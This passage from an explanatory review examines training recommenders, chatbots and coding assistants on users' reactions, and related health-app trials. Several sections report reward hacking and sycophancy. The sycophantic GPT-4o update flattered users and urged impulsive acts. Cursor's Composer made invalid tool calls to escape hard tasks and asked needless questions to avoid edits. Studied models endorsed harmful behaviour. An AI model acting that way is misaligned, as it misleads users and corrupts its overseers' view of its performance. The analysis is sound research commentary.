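The Meta experiment had a separate problem with its control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study, many of them meant to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell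 by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. These changes may therefore explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds, and the usual algorithm may have reduced untrustworthy content less than the experiment suggested.

Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News. An independent observer of the project said the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The dispute mostly concerns what people saw, and it doesn't overturn the finding that their attitudes stayed the same. But it shows that a company can change the control condition during an experiment, which makes a live feed hard to study. The same could have happened during the X experiment without the researchers knowing.

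A later study by the same collaboration, described in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), removed sources of repeated falsehoods from people's feeds and again found no measurable change in beliefs. Most users had rarely seen such sources, so there was little to remove. Low exposure, rather than a lasting effect, may also explain part of the earlier null result.

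### Changing the order of posts

Removing something from a feed does sometimes change people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users in real time. A language model scored political posts on eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated posts with at least four of the eight as polarising. It left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved polarising posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

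People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with an unaltered feed (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, unlike the results of the X experiment on policy opinions. The posts also changed how angry and sad people felt while reading, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey.

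So the asymmetry between switching on and off doesn't always hold. Feelings towards the other party may depend on what someone has read recently, while an opinion about Ukraine may persist once she has formed it. The interventions also differed. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the polarising posts by 91%, whereas a switch to the chronological feed leaves a user with whatever the accounts she follows post. This difference may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, while Piccardi and colleagues' more targeted change to the same platform produced one.

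The novelty of a different feed might wear off after a week. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a similar experiment for six months with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. For example, one moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

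Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation very slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05), including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. For comparison, the researchers note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Seven of the ten main outcomes they had registered in advance, including support for political violence and knowledge of the news, didn't change significantly. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the two alternatives that added news or posts that challenge political stereotypes.

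Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, although one of the five alternative rankings reduced it there. A ranking that makes people a little less hostile doesn't always reduce engagement, so engagement and users' interests don't always conflict.

Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for people to finish adjusting, because industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. That supports the claim that the effect would last as long as the new ranking stayed in use. Finding out what would happen afterwards would again require a post-period.

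Experiments that randomise individuals also leave most of the platform unchanged. The participants' friends still saw the old feed, and politicians and journalists still wrote for it. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people who post for attention would adapt, as editors do when a recommender rewards clickbait headlines. Stray and colleagues expect this to make their alternatives more effective, since constructive posts would reach more people. But writers might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores as constructive, which they have no reason to do during a trial with a few thousand scattered users.

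## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

The feed experiments compared whole ranking systems, so they couldn't show which reward had changed people. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training an assistant partly on its own users' reactions, and they name the reactions they used. The companies wrote a lot about how the assistants changed but little about how the users did. Most of the evidence on users comes from separate studies of advice and of real conversations.

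### Heart reactions at Meta

People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the rate at which a person left hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But someone who already likes the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay.

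Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict hearts, using a million examples in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users left hearts. But the model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

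Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on annotators' judgments. The versions differed in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, users got one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

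| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts, live | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The researchers calculated statistical significance as though every prompt were independent, but the test assigned users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. The 28% increase (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹) is strong enough to remain significant after accounting for this, but the 9.7% increase (p = 0.034) may not be.

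The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret as a percentage, because the scores have no natural zero. If they are on the usual scale for models trained on pairs of answers, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data, so the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

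These sign-offs explain few of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice as many hearts as others, raising their share by 2 percentage points should increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must come from something else, and Han and colleagues think it was mainly a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Checking whether a warmer reply about someone's marriage was also a worse one is much harder than counting goodbyes. The researchers say that reading examples by hand doesn't scale and misses subtle changes. For now they limit the weight on hearts, and suggest that future training could reward hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

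### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the cause of the changes is fairly clear. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 combined several changes, and the company has been more tentative about what went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including the addition of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

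OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the combined changes weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it likely amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Training the same model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would help to separate these causes, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

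None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding and chat quality, and the safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. But such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that earns better ratings by agreeing with people should therefore do well on these tests, whether or not it serves them better.

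Some of OpenAI's expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

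The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had 500 million weekly users at the time. Restoring the old model couldn't reverse anything that people had done on the new one's advice, and neither statement includes an estimate of how often people acted on that advice.

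OpenAI then said it would start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It said it would tell users about even subtle changes, which it hadn't done in April.

In the first statement, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, a longer horizon reduces the reward for flattery if people soon tire of it, but increases the reward if flattery makes them more attached to the chatbot.

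### Cursor's coding assistants

Programmers can notice a bad answer more easily than most users, because the code may not run. Cursor has trained two tools on programmers' reactions: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, which writes and edits code on request.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain Tab's reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

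$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to stay silent whenever p is below 25%. With a more complicated reward of the same kind, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01. For the same amount of coding, then, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer.

Composer, which Cursor updates as often as every five hours, also improved. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. They also found two kinds of reward hacking.

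Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A score of zero for making no suggestion is sensible for Tab, which shouldn't suggest anything when it can't guess the next edit, but the same scoring encouraged Composer to avoid hard tasks. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

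Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking more, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits until the team changed the reward. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask fewer questions, also because of what its reward happened to count.

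Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, cheating only raises the score, whereas real users who need working code will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

The team's own examples only partly support this. The team caught the needless questions by monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints. A single clarifying question looks reasonable to the programmer who receives it, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone counts edits over many sessions. A user could notice a broken tool call more easily, but the team was discarding those examples, so the user's annoyance couldn't affect training. Engineers also catch odd habits in simulators. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*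 (2026) describes a later model, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, that left long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal. The team added rewards to correct such habits.

Real users expose a reward hack if they can see the failure and the reward records their reaction. An edit that crashes the program usually meets both conditions, but one that leaves a security hole may not. The hole can stay in the codebase for months, with the edit counted as a success all that time, while Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour. The reward could also rise without the edits getting better, if programmers come to trust the assistant, check its work less and so keep more of its edits.

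### Advice that people like

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel can't test it by running it, as they could with code, and may never find out whether it was good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agreeable advice affects people and whether they prefer it.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or is thinking of doing. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had answered yes. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the person's behaviour 51% of the time on average. For statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the figure was 47%. Across these and a set of ordinary advice questions, they report that models affirmed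 users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared agreeable replies with critical ones. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a single reply. One of these also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like), and the other varied its stated source (a person or an AI). In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeable reply on ratings from 1 to 7.

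| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the advice that left them less willing to make amends. When they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical advice. The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

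Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. If this holds more widely, the cheerfulness of Meta's chatbot matters less than whether it also agreed with people more often, which Han and colleagues didn't measure.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their own conflict, and for them a weaker wish to apologise isn't harmful. "Dependence" in the paper's title is a strong word for what the researchers measured, which was whether people said they would come back after a single exchange.

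### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap between approval and benefit in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include Claude confirming a delusion, declaring someone's partner "toxic", or writing every message in a courtship for the user to send.

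Severe cases were rare, occurring by Anthropic's estimate in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

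The researchers also applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so topic alone doesn't explain it. But the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may just have been pleased to get help with a difficult message.

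When the transcript suggested that disempowerment had actually happened, approval was well below average if people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But approval stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs.

This contrast partly follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. They recognised a false belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Even so, the contrast points to a limit of delayed feedback. Asking people a week later might reveal that they regret sending a message, but not that they still hold a false belief, as in Bob's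 case.

Companies don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, and kept the reply with the highest score. Choosing from more replies barely changed how common disempowering answers were. The scoring model therefore didn't share the bias towards such answers that users' ratings suggest, but it didn't select against them either.

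Users usually asked for the behaviour that worried the researchers. They wanted Claude to tell them what to do, say who was right or write messages for them, and they seldom objected to the result. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was due to a change in the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings.

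### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People kept using GPT-4o for several months after the April rollback. On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model came back only for paying subscribers.

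*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person called it a partner in a creative business, and others mourned a friend. Many resented having had no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, though the posts can show only an association. They came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were. For comparison, Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations.

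*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared reactions in Japanese and English and found large differences. It also warns that people attached to a model may experience even a safety improvement as the loss of a companion. It recommends giving notice, introducing changes gradually and keeping the old and new models available together for a while.

OpenAI did some of this the second time it tried to retire GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after the first attempt. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably includes the many free users who couldn't choose it, in which case it understates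 the model's popularity among those who could. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

A common complaint was that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o and two newer models. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Early in a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

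If these scores are right, the model people wanted back was the one more likely to fail to notice that they were in danger. But an AI judge gave the scores, using a tool made by the researchers' own company, and most of the scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for differences. The scripted users also had no history with GPT-4o. Someone who had talked to it every day for a year may have missed its manner, which an empathy score doesn't measure.

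OpenAI says that the protests directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. On Cheng and colleagues' evidence, a warmer tone need not distort people's judgment, provided the model doesn't also agree with them more. But the people who asked for this warmth had become used to it while talking to GPT-4o. As with a retrained feed, GPT-4o helped form the preferences that OpenAI used to design later models, and OpenAI can't tell from the feedback whether those people would have wanted the same warmth before using GPT-4o.

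## Health trials in which an algorithm prompts patients

Unlike ChatGPT's users, people who join a trial of a brushing or exercise app say beforehand how they want to change, which is close to the advance permission that Ashton and Franklin proposed for recommenders. These trials openly aim to influence behaviour. The algorithm's reward is also often based on a health measure, such as the seconds of brushing that a sensor in the toothbrush records, so winning the patient's approval does not itself increase the reward.

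### Randomising each prompt

In a *micro-randomised trial*, a program randomises each person many times, whereas an A/B test normally assigns each person to one version for the whole experiment. At each *decision point*, such as an hour before bedtime, the program sends or withholds a prompt with a known probability. Researchers can then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do without one.

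HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more, began with a 42-day trial among sedentary adults. At each decision point, the app sent an activity suggestion with a probability of 0.6, and the researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

The analysis gets harder once an algorithm sets the probabilities. Suppose a patient has 100 good evenings, when she would brush for 100 seconds without a prompt, and 100 bad ones, when she would brush for 30. A prompt always adds 10 seconds. The algorithm sends one on 20% of the good evenings and 80% of the bad ones. She then averages 54 seconds with a prompt and 86 without, so the prompts appear to do harm. Dividing each result by the probability of the action taken corrects this:

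$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_t Y_t}{\pi_t} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y_t}{1-\pi_t}\right]$$

Here A_t is 1 if the program sent a prompt at decision point t and 0 otherwise, π_t is the probability of sending one, and Y_t is the outcome. In the example, the correction gives 75 − 65 = 10 seconds, which is the true effect. It fails if π_t is ever 0 or 1, so researchers usually keep the algorithm's probabilities away from those values.

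The same data can show whether people get used to the prompts. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) suggests testing whether the effect depends on how many days someone has been in the study. In HeartSteps, the effect of the walking suggestions faded, and by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect it, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). A small effect may have gone undetected, since an estimate for the later days uses less data.

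A micro-randomised trial measures what one more prompt does to people who already get prompts at the current rate. To find out how those people would have done without the app, researchers need a separate comparison group that doesn't have it.

### How Oralytics charges for burden

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each patient got a toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the patient usually brushed, the algorithm either sent a prompt or did not. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes the planned prompts, which included feedback on recent brushing, dental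 facts, and chances to win a gift for the patient or a charity.

The state has four parts: whether it is morning or evening, how well the patient brushed over the past week, how many prompts she received that week, and whether she opened the app the day before. A linear model, shared by all patients, estimates how much a prompt would add to the reward in each state. The algorithm refits the model every Sunday and sends prompts more often in states where the model gives a higher probability that they help.

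Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, worked out the reward before the trial. It starts from a brushing score,

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

where B is the time spent brushing and P the time spent pressing too hard, both in seconds. The cap at 180 removes any incentive to make people brush for longer than three minutes. The reward is Q − C, where C is a cost that applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt:

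$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{B} > 111]\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

B̄ is the patient's average score over the past week, and Ā is the share of decision points at which the algorithm sent a prompt. Both give more weight to recent days. Each **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. The first penalty is for sending too many prompts to someone who already brushes well, and the second is for sending too many to anyone.

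In 2022 the team planned to set both weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, at 100, subject to review. If a patient brushed well and had recently been prompted more than half the time, another prompt would then have to add more than 100 seconds of brushing to be worth sending. If she had been prompted more than 80% of the time, the two costs would total 200, more than the maximum reward for a brushing session.

The cost is there because the algorithm is a contextual bandit, which does not look ahead. A learner with a longer horizon would send a prompt only if

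$$\text{extra brushing now} > \text{brushing lost later because of the prompt}$$

and would have to estimate the right-hand side from data. With 140 decision points per patient, the team did not expect to have enough data for that, so it wrote a rule for the right-hand side instead. The algorithm therefore takes account of one delayed effect and can't discover others. That limits how well it can serve patients, but it also keeps it from learning a strategy of influence that pays off over several weeks.

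The team chose the weights that produced the most total brushing in simulation, so the burden penalty limits annoyance only as far as annoyance is expected to reduce brushing.

To account for delayed effects, the designers of the second version of HeartSteps used data from the first trial to estimate how a suggestion affects later walking, and added that estimate to the reward. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a "dosage" variable that tracks burden from recent treatment. Oralytics also accounts for how well the patient is already doing.

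### Simulated patients who tire of prompts

The Oralytics team tested its reward on simulated patients built from 13 people's brushing records, in which 48% of sessions had no brushing. Nobody had sent those people any prompts, so the researchers had to assume how patients would respond. They also assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse.

In the simulation, patients who got too many prompts became less responsive. Depending on the version, their response fell to 80% or 50% of its former size, or to nothing. After a week, the response shrank again if prompts were still too frequent, and otherwise recovered completely. In all three versions, an algorithm with no penalty for burdening patients led to the least brushing, both on average and at the 25th percentile of patients.

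But the simulated patients tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds written into the cost, so the test's design favoured including a cost. The test was more useful for choosing the size of the weights. HeartSteps gives some independent support for the idea that responses fade, but not for these thresholds or for full recovery after a quieter week.

### Fixed rules and live monitoring

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register such trials in advance. The registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists the effect of a prompt on brushing as the primary aim and engagement with the app as a secondary one. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) mentions a ten-person pilot in spring 2023. After the pilot, the team kept the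 algorithm's learning method fixed, though its policy could change every week. Adjusting the reward halfway through would have made it unclear exactly what the trial had tested.

They therefore had to plan for faults. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by urgency. Red faults harm patients' experience or ruin the data, yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green faults only need to be recorded for later analysis. Staff checked for two red faults, unreasonable numbers of prompts and probabilities outside the agreed limits, and found neither.

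Ordinary software trouble was more common. The service that ran the algorithm went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 patients and then 24. Phones could use the last schedule they had received, because each morning the system prepared prompts for all of a patient's remaining days. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few patients had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had sent out blank schedules because it didn't wait long enough for the real ones. Another fault made seven patients' data unusable.

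### What the trial found

Trella and colleagues looked at what the algorithm had learned in 16 states, using data from the other 72 patients. To see whether chance could explain a pattern, they simulated the trial 500 times with patients for whom prompts made no difference in the state concerned. They highlight three results:

| Time of day | Recent brushing score | Recent share of prompts | Opened app the day before | Apparent effect of a prompt | Could chance explain it? |
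|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Helps | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Doesn't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Helps | Yes |

The second row is the most persuasive. The algorithm started the trial assuming that a prompt would add about 53 seconds on the day after a patient opened the app, but the data contradicted this. The third row shows why the check matters, because a chart of the algorithm's estimates over time looked like steady learning. However, the researchers judged these patterns from plots, and with 16 states, one or two might stand out by chance.

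The trial may provide little evidence about the effect of the burden penalty. In about three quarters of the data, the recent share of prompts was 45% or lower. If the trial kept the thresholds planned in 2022, the penalty seldom applied. The penalty may have kept prompts infrequent, or the algorithm might have sent few without it.

None of this shows that Oralytics improved anyone's brushing. The paper leaves the registered health analysis to later work, and the trial had no comparison group without the app. A randomised trial that appears to be the planned second phase is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants for this trial, with a start date in January 2026 and an end date in September 2027. MedPath gives the main outcome as the change in brushing over 19 weeks.

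### Learning between deployments

Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with people as a cycle in which an algorithm learns while it is in use, researchers analyse the data offline, and they then redesign the system and deploy it again. HeartSteps has been through this cycle several times. The first version only randomised its suggestions. Researchers used its data to set the starting assumptions, choose the features and build the simulated users for the second version, which learned online. Between versions they have also dropped suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the reward.

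This resembles the retraining loop described earlier, except that people work out what the data can support before they redeploy the algorithm, and its choices are kept partly random to help them do so. The drawback is that some patients get a prompt, or miss one, against the algorithm's best estimate of what would help them.

Even this careful version is difficult because the data are scarce and noisy. Within a single Oralytics patient, brushing scores had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If the algorithm sent a prompt at half of a patient's 140 decision points, and the sessions were independent, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 10.5 seconds, so a real benefit of 10 seconds would be hard to distinguish from no benefit. Pooling data from 72 patients would cut the standard error to about 1.2 seconds.

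Pooling also assumes that one policy suits everyone. In a simulation based on the trial data, the shared policy achieved an average score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for separate policies. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, though a difference of 0.3 seconds makes no practical difference to dental health. Pooling also complicates the later statistical analysis, because each patient's prompts depend on everyone else's data.

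Patients' responses to prompts also change over time. The Oralytics algorithm had no term for how long a patient had been in the trial, so it could represent fading interest only indirectly, through recent prompts, brushing and app use. The population can change too, and results from one group may not hold for the next. HeartSteps moved from sedentary adults to people with mildly raised blood pressure and then to people with obesity.

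### A trial that aims to change what people enjoy

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the ADAPT trial, which uses the HeartSteps app and was due to begin in autumn 2026. Besides prompting heart patients to walk, the trial aims to make them feel better about being active, in the hope that they will stay active. About 75 of the 150 patients will get suggestions from a learning algorithm for 36 weeks. The algorithm's reward comes from their answers to a weekly questionnaire about how exercise feels.

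The algorithm gets one questionnaire a week as feedback on 12 decisions, and any burden on patients may take another week to show. The researchers tested five versions of the algorithm on simulated patients, based on data from 28 people in an earlier trial. Only the version that learned to divide each week's result among the 12 decisions did better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Its advantage was small unless the researchers made the simulated effect of suggestions large. A weekly discount factor (γ) of 0.9 worked better than 0.5, which gives little weight to anything more than two weeks away.

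This closely resembles the case of Diana and her personal trainer. The algorithm tries to change a patient's feelings, and the patient reports those feelings as the reward, so ADAPT has an influence incentive by design. This is acceptable because the patients have signed up for a programme meant to help them become more active, a condition that lies outside the reward. The incentive still needs monitoring because a patient could come to feel better about exercise without doing more of it.

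### What companies could copy

Much of the method would work better at a company than in a clinic. A company that sends phone notifications could withhold some at random, record the probability of sending each one, and measure how responses fade among millions of people. It could also prepare safe defaults for when the algorithm fails. The method is harder to apply to feeds and chatbots, because someone who opens an app or asks a question expects a response, and these products have no obvious equivalent of sending nothing.

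A burden penalty is also easy to copy, but its effect depends on the outcome it protects. In Oralytics, that outcome is future brushing. In an app that earns money per minute of viewing, it would be future viewing, and the highest-reward policy would send as many notifications as people will tolerate without switching them off.

A trial meant to improve health may still reward its algorithm for something else. Trella and colleagues also describe MiWaves, a trial of prompts meant to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, in which the algorithm was rewarded for engagement with the app and the prompts. The designers may have good reason to think that engagement leads to less cannabis use, but many companies similarly assume that engagement with their products benefits users. MiWaves participants did report their cannabis use, so researchers can check the designers' assumption against those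 reports.

Other safeguards depend on the trial being small and its participants selected. Oralytics patients had to consent to ten weeks of data collection, and the trial excluded people without home Wi-Fi or with living situations too erratic for reliable data. A public app also reaches those people, usually after they accept terms that few of them have read. The Oralytics algorithm also uses so few features that researchers can list typical states and see what it does in each, which they could not do for the range of conversations people have with a chatbot.

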